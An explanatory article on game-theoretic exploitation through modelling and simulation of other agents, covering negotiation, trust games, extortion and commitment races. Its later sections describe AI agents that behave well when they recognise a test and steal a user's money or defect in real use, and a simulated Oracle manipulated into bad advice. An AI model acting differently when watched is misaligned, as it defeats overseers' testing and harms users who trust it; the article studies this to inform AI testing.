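# Exploitation of agents by other agents that model them: assumptions and objections

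## What it means for one agent to exploit another by modelling it

Exploitation by modelling happens when one agent predicts or simulates another and uses the result to gain at the other's expense. A poker player does this after working out when an opponent bluffs. The idea comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. AI researchers study it because anyone who has a program's code can run a copy and watch what it does, which nobody can do with a person. The two agents usually meet, as in a negotiation or a game, but an agent can also be harmed without ever meeting the other, because it believes it may be inside the other's simulation.

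*Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that negotiates by simulating its counterpart. A seller whose item costs 43 to make bargains repeatedly with the same buyer, who can spend at most 63. Neither knows the other's figure. Before each move, the program has a language model imitate the counterpart, based on the record of earlier talks. It drafts five possible messages, simulates the rest of the conversation after each one, and sends the message that led to the best result. With Claude, Qwen and Llama models alike, this method did better than the same model without simulation, both as buyer and as seller. Any agreed price splits the same 20 between the two sides, so a better price for one is a worse price for the other. Some of the gain may also have come from closing deals that would otherwise have failed, which would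 not have left the counterpart worse off.

*"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case* (David Matolcsi, 2024) tells a story in which an AI is exploited by agents that never contact it. Humanity has built an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that only makes honest predictions. In a crisis with an alien civilisation, people ask it whether their President will approve, ten years later, of how they handled things if they go to war, and if they give in to the aliens' demands for territory. On ordinary evidence war looks better, since the humans would very probably win. But the Oracle reasons that its situation would take little computation to simulate, because a simulation need contain only the Oracle and what it observes, and that there might be millions of simulated decisions for every real one of this weight. It concludes that it is probably in a simulation, most likely run by a civilisation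 whose values are closer to the aliens' than to the humans', and that such a civilisation would make the simulated President approve of surrender. So the Oracle predicts approval for surrender, and the humans, who live in base reality (the world that is not itself a simulation), hand over the territory.

### The terms

An agent is a person, organisation or program that pursues goals with some independence. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) usually reserves the word for more autonomous and goal-directed AI systems, but acknowledges that the boundary is unclear. The exploiter is the agent that gains by predicting or simulating another agent, the target, which loses as a result.

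A prediction is any forecast of what an agent will do, however it was made. For example, a shopkeeper who knows that a regular customer always haggles can predict that the customer will haggle next time. A simulation is a prediction made by running a copy or close imitation of the agent on chosen inputs, as the negotiator does with its imitation of its counterpart.

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) defines a best response as a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against a given strategy of the other player. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In one of the paper's examples, two players each pick a whole number from 1 to N. If the numbers match, the second player pays 1 to the first; if they differ,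 the first pays 1 to the second. Let N be 10. Against someone who always picks 7, the first player's best response is 7. At the Nash equilibrium, both players pick each number with probability 0.1, and the first player's average payoff per round is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.8.

If the first player has a perfect simulation of the second, the first player wins 1 every round. This depends on the simulation revealing the actual number the second player is about to pick, including the result of any randomising, which Kovařík and his co-authors explicitly assume. A simulation that revealed only that the second player picks at random would not help the first player in this game.

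The remaining terms concern belief. A credence is a degree of belief written as a number, so someone who is 80% confident of something has a credence of 0.8 (*Bayesian Epistemology*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A prior is the set of probabilities that an agent gives to hypotheses before it sees the evidence. To revise them by Bayesian updating, the agent multiplies each prior probability by how likely the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose a seller thinks there is a one in four chance that a buyer is in a hurry, and that nine in ten hurried buyers reply within a minute, while three in ten of the others do. If the buyer replies within a minute, the products are 0.25 × 0.9 and 0.75 × 0.3. Both equal 0.225, so the seller should now put the chance that the buyer is in a hurry at one half.

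### A working definition

Philosophers mostly use the word "exploitation" for a wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines it as taking unfair advantage of someone, and contrasts this with the chess player who exploits a weakness in an opponent's defence, whom nobody condemns. The chess player's sense is the more useful one for agents that model each other, because it leaves fairness open and turns on who gains, who loses and why. In that sense, one agent exploits another by modelling it when all of the following hold:

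- the exploiter's expected payoff is higher than at a stated baseline;
- the target's expected payoff is lower than at the same baseline;
- the exploiter's model of the target makes the difference, so that both changes would disappear if the exploiter knew no more about this target than about agents in general.

The baseline needs stating because whether an agent counts as exploited can depend on it. Someone who sells a bottle of water for $1,000 to a hiker lost in the desert leaves the hiker better off than no sale would, but worse off than a sale at a fair price would. For most purposes, the natural baseline is the same encounter without the model. This baseline gives a clear answer in the number game, where the simulation raises the first player's payoff from −0.8 to 1 a round and lowers the second's from 0.8 to −1.

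The definition does not require the exploiter to intend harm. The loss may also fall on someone other than the target. In the Oracle's case, it falls on the humans who relied on the Oracle, which itself has no stake in where the border runs. Hammond and colleagues call whoever an agent acts on behalf of its "principal". A loss to the target's principal has to count as the target's loss, or the definition would exclude the Oracle's case on a technicality.

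Game theorists have a similar but narrower measure called exploitability. *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) defines the exploitability of a strategy as what an opponent earns by playing the best response to it, minus what the opponent would earn at equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's winnings are the other's losses, this number is both the exploiter's largest possible gain and the target's loss. In other games the gain and the loss can differ, which is why the definition needs a separate condition for the target. Kovařík and colleagues analyse a game of trust in which the ability to simulate one player can leave both better off, in which case neither has exploited the other.

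### Hard cases

A trade can be fair even when the agents know each other well. The encyclopedia's entry on exploitation gives the example of a used television that the seller would sell for as little as $50 and the buyer would buy for as much as $100. They settle on $75, which leaves each of them $25 better off. If both know the other's limit and still settle on $75, neither loses anything from being known. If only the seller knows the other's limit, and holds out for $99, the buyer gains just $1. The buyer still prefers that to no deal, but the seller's knowledge has cost the buyer $24.

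So two agents can model each other well and still deal fairly, and some experimental evidence supports this. In a second game that Liu and colleagues ran, each agent starts with resources worth 25 to it, most of them units that the other agent values more. A complete swap would raise the value of each agent's resources to 75. The agents' combined value was highest when each rehearsed against a simulation of the other. But one agent can lose even when the total is high, so the result is consistent with mutual benefit but doesn't establish it.

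A lie told to a stranger falls outside the definition. A swindler who sends one false story to ten thousand addresses knows something about people but nothing about any particular reader, so the fraud doesn't depend on a model of the target. The definition does cover a swindler who studies one victim and picks a story that this victim will believe. The distinction is less clear for software. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that many AI systems derive from the same base model, which may make it easier for them to reason about one another. Two such programs could therefore model each other fairly well the first time they interact.

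A software break-in exploits an agent by modelling it only if the attack depends on the agent's choices. An intruder who finds a bug in a server and rewrites the files of the agent running on it has used knowledge of the server, and the attack would have worked the same way whatever the agent's character. In an example from Kovařík and his co-authors, two partners earn 100 each from a joint business, and one of them locks the profit behind a four-letter password. There are 456,976 possible passwords and a wrong guess means jail, so a blind guess isn't worth the risk. A partner who can simulate the other's choice of password gets it right the first time and ends with 200, while the victim, if they joined the business despite this danger, ends with −10. This is also a break-in, but it succeeds because the thief can model the victim.

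A player can also win at an opponent's expense without modelling it, simply by being dealt better cards. In a short match, it is hard to tell from the winnings which was the cause. Caen and colleagues separated the two by running two players through the same fixed sequence of deals against each opponent and comparing their winnings. One was a program that learns an opponent's habits and adjusts to them, and the other always played the equilibrium strategy. The game was Leduc Hold'em, a form of poker with a six-card deck. Against a wildly aggressive opponent, the adaptive program won 0.839 big blinds a hand (the big blind is poker's standard unit of stake) and the equilibrium player won 0.018, so about 0.82 a hand came from playing differently on the same cards. Against an opponent that called only somewhat too often, the adaptive program did worse than the equilibrium player by 0.171 big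 blinds a hand.

An agent can also model another accurately and gain nothing from it. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had language-model agents bargain over ten terms of a car sale, with 100 trials in each condition, and scored each side's result from 0 (the same as walking away) to 1 (ideal). In one condition the sellers received a ranked list of what the buyer cared about. Their written reasoning showed that they understood the list, but their average score fell from 0.446 to 0.402 while the buyers' rose from 0.650 to 0.719. The sellers had used the list to decide what to concede, and asked for little in return. The models in these trials, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, date from 2025, and stronger ones may well bargain better. Still, a test that shows only that one agent can describe another's preferences is not evidence of exploitation.

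### With contact and without it

When the agents meet, the exploiter takes some action towards the target, such as making an offer, placing a bet or picking a number. It mainly needs to be able to predict the target. Liu and colleagues proved that no single strategy in their negotiation games is best against every counterpart, so it is useful to know the particular counterpart. They also proved that the loss from an imperfect imitation grows at most in proportion to the imitation's total error over the counterpart's turns. If the prediction comes from a simulation, the simulated agent must also be unable to tell that it is in one, or unable to use that fact. Kovařík and colleagues list this requirement among the limits of their approach and expect it to become harder to meet as AI agents grow more capable.

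The target does not need to model the exploiter. It only has to behave as the exploiter expects. For example, a buyer that always accepts the third offer loses money to any seller who has noticed the pattern, whatever the buyer believes about sellers. Threats are an exception, because a threat influences only a target that has some view of whether the other side will carry it out.

Without contact, exploitation depends on the target's own reasoning. The exploiter still has to predict the target, which is harder because it must work out what sort of agents exist somewhere it cannot observe and run simulations that they could not distinguish from their own situation. But this does not affect the target unless it thinks about possible simulators, judges that it is probably in one of their simulations, and forms a view of what they want. *Modeling distant superintelligences*, an article on the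 AI alignment reference site Arbital, lists coerced beliefs of this kind among the dangers of letting an AI think about such minds. It also lists blackmail, in which the AI imagines what a simulator would do to it unless it complied. The article adds that an agent is safe from these dangers to the extent that it cannot model a dangerous mind. Understanding other agents, which is mostly a protection in a negotiation, therefore makes the target vulnerable here.

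The target must also act on its conclusion, which is a separate step from reaching it. The Oracle answers with only the probability of what it will observe. Matolcsi argues that this was the humans' mistake, and the biggest in the story, because a decision matters far more in base reality than in a simulation that takes little compute. An adviser that weighted each possibility by its stakes could believe it was almost certainly in a simulation and still recommend war.

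The story also shows that the same harm can occur without an exploiter. If the Oracle wrongly supposed that simulators existed, the humans would still follow its bad advice and lose the same territory. By the definition, nobody would have exploited them, because nobody would have gained by modelling the Oracle.

### Origins

In 1934 Heinrich von Stackelberg analysed commitment, in which one side fixes its choice in advance for the other to see. John Nash introduced his equilibrium in 1950, and in 1951 George Brown described how a player could learn by best-responding to an opponent's past play. In 1969 Robert Nozick published on Newcomb's problem, in which a person chooses after a predictor has forecast the choice. McAfee (1984), Howard (1988) and Tennenholtz (2004) studied players that can read each other's programs. Rolf Nelson suggested in 2007 that people might use the threat of simulation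 to influence an AI. In 2014 Nick Bostrom wrote about anthropic capture, in which one agent influences another by making it think it is probably in the first agent's simulation. Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that a prior favouring simple hypotheses could give influence to agents with their own aims. Mark Xu expanded the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), and Matolcsi recast it in 2024.

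## When simulating another agent pays, and for whom

In the number game, a perfect simulation of the opponent turns a losing position into a sure win. In other games, simulation can help both players, help only the simulated one, or harm both. Kovařík and colleagues showed this with a model they call a simulation game. It starts from a game in which two players each pick an action without seeing the other's, and gives one of them, the simulator, an extra option. The simulator can give up an amount c of its payoff to learn which action the other player will take, and then play a best response to it. The simulated player knows about this option but not whether the simulator has used it.

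### The value of a simulation

The value of simulating another player depends on how unpredictable that player is. A buyer who already knows that a seller never accepts less than $50 gains nothing by simulating the seller to learn that.

The value of information of simulating is the average payoff the simulator would get if it always learned the other player's action in advance, minus the best average payoff it can get by knowing only the probabilities. If the other player takes action b with probability p(b), and the simulator's payoff from playing a against b is u(a, b), then the value is

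Σ p(b) · max u(a, b) − max Σ p(b) · u(a, b),

where the sums run over the other player's actions and the maxima over the simulator's. The value is never negative, and it is zero when a single action is best against everything the other player might do.

Simulating adds this value to the simulator's payoff and subtracts c, so the simulator should never simulate if the value is below c and always simulate if it is above c. A simulator that simulates only some of the time must be indifferent between the two options, so in any such equilibrium the value of information equals c. The simulated player brings this about by being just unpredictable enough to make them equal.

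### A game of trust

Alice has savings of $100,000, and a company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage them. If the AI cooperates, Alice and Bobble split a profit of $50,000. But Bobble may have told the AI to fake a malfunction and take all $150,000. Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox first, and she then trusts it only if it cooperates in the simulation. The table gives payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first and Bobble's second.

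| | AI cooperates | AI betrays |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts blindly | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice simulates | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without the last row, Bobble does better by betraying Alice whenever she trusts it. She expects this and walks out, and both get 0.

Suppose Alice can simulate the AI, Bobble, and let q be the probability that it betrays her. Blind trust earns her 25(1 − q) − 100q on average, or 25 − 125q. Simulating earns her 25(1 − q) − 7, or 18 − 25q, since she collects 25 if Bobble cooperates, avoids the loss if it doesn't, and gives up 7 either way. The two are equal when 100q = 7, so Bobble must betray with probability 7% for Alice to be indifferent between them. Here 100q is the value of the information she gets from simulating, and 7 is what she gives up to get it.

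Alice's probabilities have to make Bobble indifferent between cooperating and betraying her. Cooperating earns Bobble 25 whether she simulates or trusts blindly. Betrayal earns it 150 if she trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates. If she trusts blindly with probability t, the two options earn Bobble the same on average when 150t = 25, so t is 1/6 and she simulates with probability 5/6. Alice then averages 25 − 125 × 0.07 = 16.25, and Bobble averages 25. Both do better than the 0 they got before, and Bobble, the simulated player, gains more.

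Lowering the cost of simulation would not make Alice simulate more often. At a cost of 1 she would still simulate five times out of six, because Bobble's payoffs have not changed, but Bobble would betray her only 1% of the time and she would average 23.75. Kovařík and colleagues proved that this pattern is general. There are finitely many threshold costs, and between them the simulator's probabilities can stay fixed while the simulated player's change linearly with the cost c.

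Simulation adds a good equilibrium to this game but doesn't remove all the bad ones. If Alice expects betrayal more than 72% of the time, a simulation is worth less than 7 to her, so she walks out without running one, and Bobble gains nothing by changing its plan. Kovařík and colleagues proved that cheap enough simulation adds an equilibrium that is better for both players in every such game in which both would be better off if the simulated player could openly commit to one action in advance.

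### A game in which the simulator loses

In the next game, Row picks U or D and Column picks L or R. Row's payoff comes first.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| D | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Column always does better with L, which gives it 3 rather than 2 when Row plays U and 1 rather than 0 when Row plays D. Row therefore expects L and plays D, so Row gets 2 and Column gets 1.

Now suppose Row can simulate Column for free and does so. If the simulation shows L, Row plays D and Column gets 1. If it shows R, Row plays U and Column gets 2. Column therefore picks R. Row's payoff falls from 2 to 1, and Column's rises from 1 to 2. The simulation in effect lets Column move first, and Row does worse because Column can count on Row to predict its choice perfectly and play the best response.

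This result depends on which equilibrium the players reach. When simulation is free, the original equilibrium, in which Row plays D without simulating and Column plays L, also remains. It disappears only if somebody pays Row to simulate, because Row then always does so. A small simulation cost c doesn't protect Row either. There is then an equilibrium in which Row simulates half the time and otherwise plays U, while Column plays L with probability c/2. Column still averages 2, and Row averages 1 − c/2.

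Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve, works in much the same way. A driver who always simulates the other and best-responds will swerve whenever the simulation shows the other going straight, so the other driver only has to go straight. Kovařík and colleagues note that paying one side to simulate removes the equilibrium that favoured that side.

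People can fall into this trap too. Poulsen (2007), in *Learning to Make Strategic Moves*, had pairs of participants divide 100 points. Player B first chose whether to see player A's demand, and A was told what B had chosen. A then demanded a share, followed by B, and neither got anything if the demands came to more than 100. B looks at A's move instead of simulating it, but the incentives are similar, because a B who looks can do no better than take what A has left.

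A demanded 63.3 points on average when B chose to look at the demand, and 49.6 when B chose not to. Bs who looked earned 31.2 on average, compared with 46.3 for those who didn't. More than 60% of Bs looked at first, but fewer than 15% did by the end of the 15 rounds. The Bs who looked may have been worse bargainers, but that can't fully explain the gap, because Bs averaged only 34.6 in another treatment where all of them had to see the demand. When A could not find out whether B would look, Bs who looked earned 33.7 and those who didn't earned 21.4. So seeing the demand was useful to B, but B was worse off when A knew B would see it.

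### Opposed interests and private information

Simulation is most clearly exploitative in zero-sum games. Kovařík and colleagues proved that in every such game, whatever simulation costs, having the option to simulate never hurts the simulator and never helps the simulated player. If the first player in the number game, with ten numbers to choose from, can simulate the second at a cost of 0.5 a round, it always does so, and its average payoff after that cost rises from −0.8 to 0.5. Simulation would benefit the first player at any cost below 1.8 a round, which is the amount the opponent loses by being simulated.

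When cooperation depends on privacy, simulation can leave both players worse off. In the joint business with a password, a partner who knows that the other can easily simulate their choice of password expects theft and refuses to join. The partner who could have stolen then also loses the benefits of the business, and so would prefer simulation to be impractical.

Kovařík and colleagues also constructed a game in which the players can reach a deal only if simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a moderate amount. The game is unfair to the simulator if it never simulates and unfair to the other player if the simulator always does, and either can refuse to play. No known method can quickly determine, for every game, whether simulation adds an equilibrium at least as good for both players as all the old ones, because the problem is co-NP-hard. If the payoffs contain no exact ties or other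 coincidences and simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount, a computer can find all the equilibria in time proportional to the size of the payoff table.

### Randomising as a defence

All these results assume that a simulation reveals the exact action, including the outcome of any randomising. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its model, Bob sends a robot to play for him, and Alice can pay to learn the probability of each action the robot might take, but not which one it will take.

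To protect Bob from Alice's simulation, his robot has to randomize its own moves. In rock-paper-scissors, if the robot picks each move with probability one third, using a source of randomness that Alice can't predict, simulating it doesn't help her. If Bob instead picks at random from three robots, each of which can play only one move, she simulates the one he has sent and wins every time.

In a zero-sum game, a simulator cannot exploit a target that randomises in the equilibrium proportions. Other proportions protect the target less. For example, if a player in the number game picks 7 with probability 0.4 and otherwise picks at random, an opponent that learns this and keeps guessing 7 averages −0.2 a round instead of −0.8. Randomising also solves the password problem, since a partner who sets a randomly generated password can safely join the business.

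But in a game of trust, the same defence can hurt the player that uses it. In the 2024 paper's version, trust earns Alice and Bob 20 each if the robot cooperates, and betrayal costs her 100 and earns him 100. A simulation costs 2. Suppose that Bob plans to send a robot that always cooperates. He would do better with one that cooperates 99% of the time, because Alice will still trust it after simulating. By the same reasoning he can go down to 85%, where her average gain from trusting the robot, 20 × 0.85 − 100 × 0.15 = 2, just covers the simulation. He can go even lower, because Alice can't get the 2 back once she has simulated. She will then trust any robot that gives her an average gain of at least zero, which means one that cooperates at least 100/120 of the time, about 83%. But at 83% her gain doesn't cover the cost of simulating, so she doesn't simulate. Bob then has no reason to cooperate,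 so she walks out. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues proved that this kind of simulation can't make both players better off in any game where the robot sees Alice's action before choosing its own.

Alice can do better if she has a third option between full trust and none, and the robot can't tell which kind of trust she has chosen. Suppose that under partial trust each of them earns 10 if the robot cooperates, while she loses 25 and he earns 25 if it betrays her. If the robot cooperates less than about 88% of the time, she now switches from full to partial trust. Bob earns less when she switches, so he has a reason not to go below 88%. At that rate she still gains about 5.9 from trusting the robot, enough to cover the cost of simulating it. The payoffs imply that in equilibrium Bob sends this robot 92% of the time and one that always betrays her the other 8%. Alice simulates about 31% of the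 time and otherwise gives partial trust without simulating. She averages roughly 3.4 and Bob averages roughly 17.2.

An agent should use randomness to hide its actions as much as it can from an opponent with opposed interests, but it may do better to be completely predictable when it needs others to trust it.

### Simulations within simulations

In the cases discussed so far, only one player simulates the other. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) let both players watch a shared simulation of their encounter before they act. Their main example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The payoffs used here are 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator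 gets 0.

A single simulation does not help, because agents that have just watched one know they are in the real encounter. Nobody will react to what they do there, so they defect.

In the paper, the simulated agents therefore watch a simulation too, and so on downwards. To stop this from going on forever, each attempt to start another simulation fails with a small probability, say 1%, and the agents at that level must then act at once. Only actions at the top level, in the real encounter, affect payoffs. An agent that has watched any number of nested simulations can't tell whether it is at the top level or inside a simulation, and with a 1% failure rate it should think there is a 99% chance that it is simulated.

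Suppose both agents cooperate as long as every simulation they have seen shows cooperation, and otherwise defect. An agent considering defection has a 1% chance of being real, in which case it would gain 2 by getting 5 instead of 3. It has a 99% chance of being simulated, in which case the agents above would see the defection and defect in turn, and its real counterpart would get 1 instead of 3. Defecting would change the real agent's payoff by an average of 0.01 × 2 − 0.99 × 2 = −1.96, so the agent cooperates. This calculation assumes that the simulated agent cares only about the real payoff, as Kovarik and colleagues stipulate. It doesn't involve any threat to harm the simulated agent.

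The paper proves that this arrangement is strategically equivalent to a repeated game in which later rounds count for less. The deepest simulation finishes first and corresponds to the first round. The folk theorem for repeated games therefore applies. If further simulations are likely enough, any achievable division of payoffs can be an equilibrium, provided that each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Some of these divisions are unfair. For example, one agent might have to accept being betrayed whenever the number of nested simulations is divisible by ten, because refusing would lead to mutual defection. Kovarik and colleagues expect that people would agree to joint simulation only if they thought they would gain from it. That makes bad outcomes less likely, but only for people who are free to refuse.

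A known limit on the number of simulations can undo the cooperation. An agent that has seen the maximum number knows it is real and defects. The agents one level down can work this out, so they have nothing to gain from cooperating either, and the same reasoning applies at each level down to the deepest. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), programs that simulate each other without a shared device can't achieve the full range of cooperative outcomes unless they share a source of randomness.

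### What the results assume

The simulator needs an accurate copy of the agent it will meet. Kovařík and colleagues point out that the other side might hand over fake source code, or change the code after sharing it. If Bobble could do this unnoticed, Alice would gain nothing by paying 7 to simulate, and she would walk out, as she would without simulation.

Small errors can also matter, and they sometimes help the simulator. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) found that even slight noise in observing the first mover's choice removes the advantage of moving first. In the game between Row and Column, suppose that Row's simulation is right 99% of the time and that Row is sure Column will play R. If the simulation shows L, Row will attribute it to error and play U anyway. But then Column can switch to L and get 3, so R is not an equilibrium choice. The only equilibrium without randomising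 is the original one, in which Row gets 2. Morgan and Vardy (2013) showed that a small cost of observing has a similar effect in many standard games. They also found that commitment regains its value if the players are less than fully rational, so the advantage may be more robust among real agents than these theorems suggest.

The target must also be unable to tell a simulation from reality, or unable to act on the difference. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) gives an example in which an AI agent looks after a user's money. Investing it is worth 1 to the agent and stealing it is worth 3, but the user first runs the agent once in simulation and won't use it if it steals there. An agent that recognises the simulation invests in it, then steals in reality and gets 3. An agent that can't tell the difference must steal with the same probability, x, in simulation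 and in reality. It passes the test with probability 1 − x and then averages 1 + 2x, so its expected payoff is (1 − x)(1 + 2x), which is greatest at x = 1/4. A single simulation therefore cuts the agent's expected payoff from 3 to 1.125, though an agent that passes still steals a quarter of the time.

Repeating the simulation makes the test much stricter. With two simulations, the agent's payoff is (1 − x)² × (1 + 2x), which is greatest when x is zero, so its best policy is never to steal. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) studies tests with many rounds and several scenarios, and notes that if an agent sometimes misbehaves, its chance of going unnoticed falls exponentially with the number of rounds.

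Simulating an agent to predict its behaviour doesn't work if the agent can recognise the test. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, conclude that if a strategic agent can distinguish tests from real use, and cares only about real use, its behaviour in tests doesn't show what it will do afterwards. The agent doesn't have to recognise every test. If real situations often contain an unmistakable sign that tests lack, it can behave well until it sees that sign, and running more tests won't catch it.

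The more of the world an agent sees, the harder it is to hide from the agent whether it is being simulated. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* gives an example in which two people each write a program that decides how much to donate to a charity, and a trusted third party runs both. The programs receive only a list of numbers, so neither can tell a simulated run from the real one. If the programs had to make the donations through their owners' online bank accounts, the third party would need a convincing replica of the bank.

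Finally, the model assumes that a simulator always best-responds to what it learns. Row loses only because of this assumption. If Row could commit to playing D whatever the simulation showed, Column would get 1 from L and 0 from R, and would go back to L. Alice, too, could stop Bob from making his robot less honest by refusing to trust any robot that cooperates less than 95% of the time. But Bob has reason to doubt that she would refuse one that cooperates 90% of the time, because she would gain 8 on average by trusting it. Kovařík and colleagues ruled out such threats to keep the model simple, and acknowledge that this limits how widely their results apply.

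## Threats and commitments aimed at agents that predict

Kovařík and colleagues left threats out of their simulation games, but an agent that can commit to a demand can also profit from a target that predicts it. If the target foresees that the demand will not change, and then does what is best for itself given that, it gives in.

In the ultimatum game, the simplest case, a proposer offers a responder some whole number of 100 units and keeps the rest if the responder accepts. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A proposer that knows the responder will accept anything above zero, since 1 is better than nothing, offers 1 and keeps 99. If the proposer instead knows that the responder refuses anything below 40, its best offer is 40, and it keeps 60.

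The proposer predicts equally well in both cases, but prediction hurts only the responder that accepts anything. A proposer with no information about the responder might think that half of all responders accept anything and half reject offers below 40. It would then earn 0.5 × 99 = 49.5 on average by offering 1 and 60 for certain by offering 40, so it would offer 40. The responder that accepts anything therefore gets 40 from this proposer, but only 1 from a proposer that has modelled it.

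Refusing any offer below 40 is itself a commitment. A responder that refuses 30 gives up 30 units and gains nothing in that encounter. The policy benefits the responder only because proposers know about it beforehand.

### Extortion in a repeated game

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found that a player can make a similar demand in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoffs are again 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 if only one player defects. An extortion strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Let e be the extortioner's average payoff over a long run, t the target's, and d the payoff for mutual defection. Press and Dyson showed how to choose the four probabilities so that

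e − d = χ(t − d),

whatever the target does. The extortion factor χ can be any number above 1. If it is 3, the extortioner's surplus over mutual defection is always three times the target's, and the target can influence only how large the two surpluses are. A longer memory doesn't help the target. Press and Dyson proved that against an opponent that remembers one round, any strategy with a longer memory gives the same scores as some strategy that also remembers only one.

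In their example with a factor of 3, the extortioner cooperates with probability 11/13 after a round in which both cooperated, 1/2 after it cooperated alone, and 7/26 after the target cooperated alone. It never cooperates after mutual defection. If the target always defects, both players soon defect every round and average a payoff of 1.

If the target always cooperates, the extortioner switches between cooperating and defecting. Let v be the share of rounds in which it cooperates. In the long run it must switch equally often in each direction, so v × 2/13 = (1 − v) × 7/26, which gives v = 7/11. The extortioner averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73, and the target averages (7 × 3)/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91. Their surpluses are 2.73 and 0.91, a ratio of three to one. Full cooperation is the target's best reply, and it gives the extortioner more than the 3 it would get from mutual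 cooperation.

A target can end up in this position without predicting anything. Press and Dyson simulated a learner that knew nothing about its opponent and adopted small changes to its strategy whenever they raised its score. Against an extortion factor of 5, the learner reached full cooperation in all ten of the runs they plotted, where the extortioner scored 3.94 and the learner 1.59. A more sophisticated target that works out the extortioner's strategy and treats it as fixed calculates the same reply.

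A target has a reason to hold out only if it believes the extortioner might change its strategy. Press and Dyson call this having a theory of mind about the opponent. Such a target can refuse to cooperate, which lowers both players' payoffs, until the extortioner accepts a lower extortion factor. The repeated game then becomes an ultimatum game. But if the extortioner has fixed its strategy and, in Press and Dyson's phrase, "gone to lunch", holding out only lowers the target's own payoff.

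Some simpler players escape extortion because they don't try to raise their own score. Tit-for-tat copies its opponent's last move, which keeps the two players' average scores equal. Against the extortioner, equal scores are possible only if both are 1, so play settles into mutual defection. If the tit-for-tat player always cooperated instead, it would average 0.91 more a round and the extortioner 2.73 more. Young (2017), in *Press-Dyson Analysis of Asynchronous, Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that tit-for-tat is also an efficient defence when the players take turns to move.

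Extortioners do badly against each other. Each surplus can be three times the other only if both are zero, so two extortioners average 1 each. Constant defectors earn the same, and *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) points out that extortion can therefore spread among them by chance.

Experiments with human players have produced conflicting results on whether extortion earns more than generosity. In a laboratory test by Hilbe and colleagues, people cooperated only half as often with extortionate strategies as with generous ones, and generosity earned more. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) reports the opposite result, and suggests that players in the earlier test may have had too little opportunity to learn. If so, extortion works better when people have more time to adapt to it.

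In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran 195 strategies through thousands of computer tournaments and found none that did well in every kind of tournament. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* (2025) describes a strategy, found by a learning program, that bases its moves on the last two rounds and reciprocates. The strategy beat a wide range of others while earning high payoffs, and it raised cooperation when introduced into a mixed population.

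### The commitment race

An extortioner that fixes its strategy and ignores the target's responses does better than one that adjusts to them, provided that the target adapts. If both sides know this, each wants to be the one that stops adjusting.

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences and ignore how the situation came about. Such an agent threatens others when it expects them to give in, and it gives in to credible threats itself. When two of them play Chicken, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins.

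A commitment comes "first" here if other agents already know about it when they choose, regardless of clock time, because agents adapt to the commitments they know about. An agent can therefore gain by committing before it has thought much about the others, even though it would commit more wisely if it thought for longer.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, gives an example in a 2026 research agenda. Two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in their demands before either learns of the other's.

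Suppose two AIs are dividing a resource worth 100, and each can commit in advance to demanding 60. If neither commits, they split it evenly. If only one commits, the other settles for 40. If both commit, both get nothing. An AI that thinks the other will commit with probability p expects 60(1 − p) from committing and 50(1 − p) + 40p from waiting, so committing is better whenever p is below one fifth. If each AI puts the chance at 10%, each expects 54 from committing and 49 from waiting, so both commit and both get nothing.

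An AI could try to avoid this by demanding 60% unless the other side has already locked in an incompatible demand. But it might decide against that because, as the Center on Long-Term Risk points out, a counterpart that sees this exception can make a high demand and count on the AI to back down.

Commitments can lead to conflict even when neither side is greedy. In Kokotajlo's main example, two AIs each resolve early on to punish anyone who bullies them. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. These are mathematical definitions of a fair division that sometimes differ. Years later the AIs meet, each sees the other as a bully, and they go to war.

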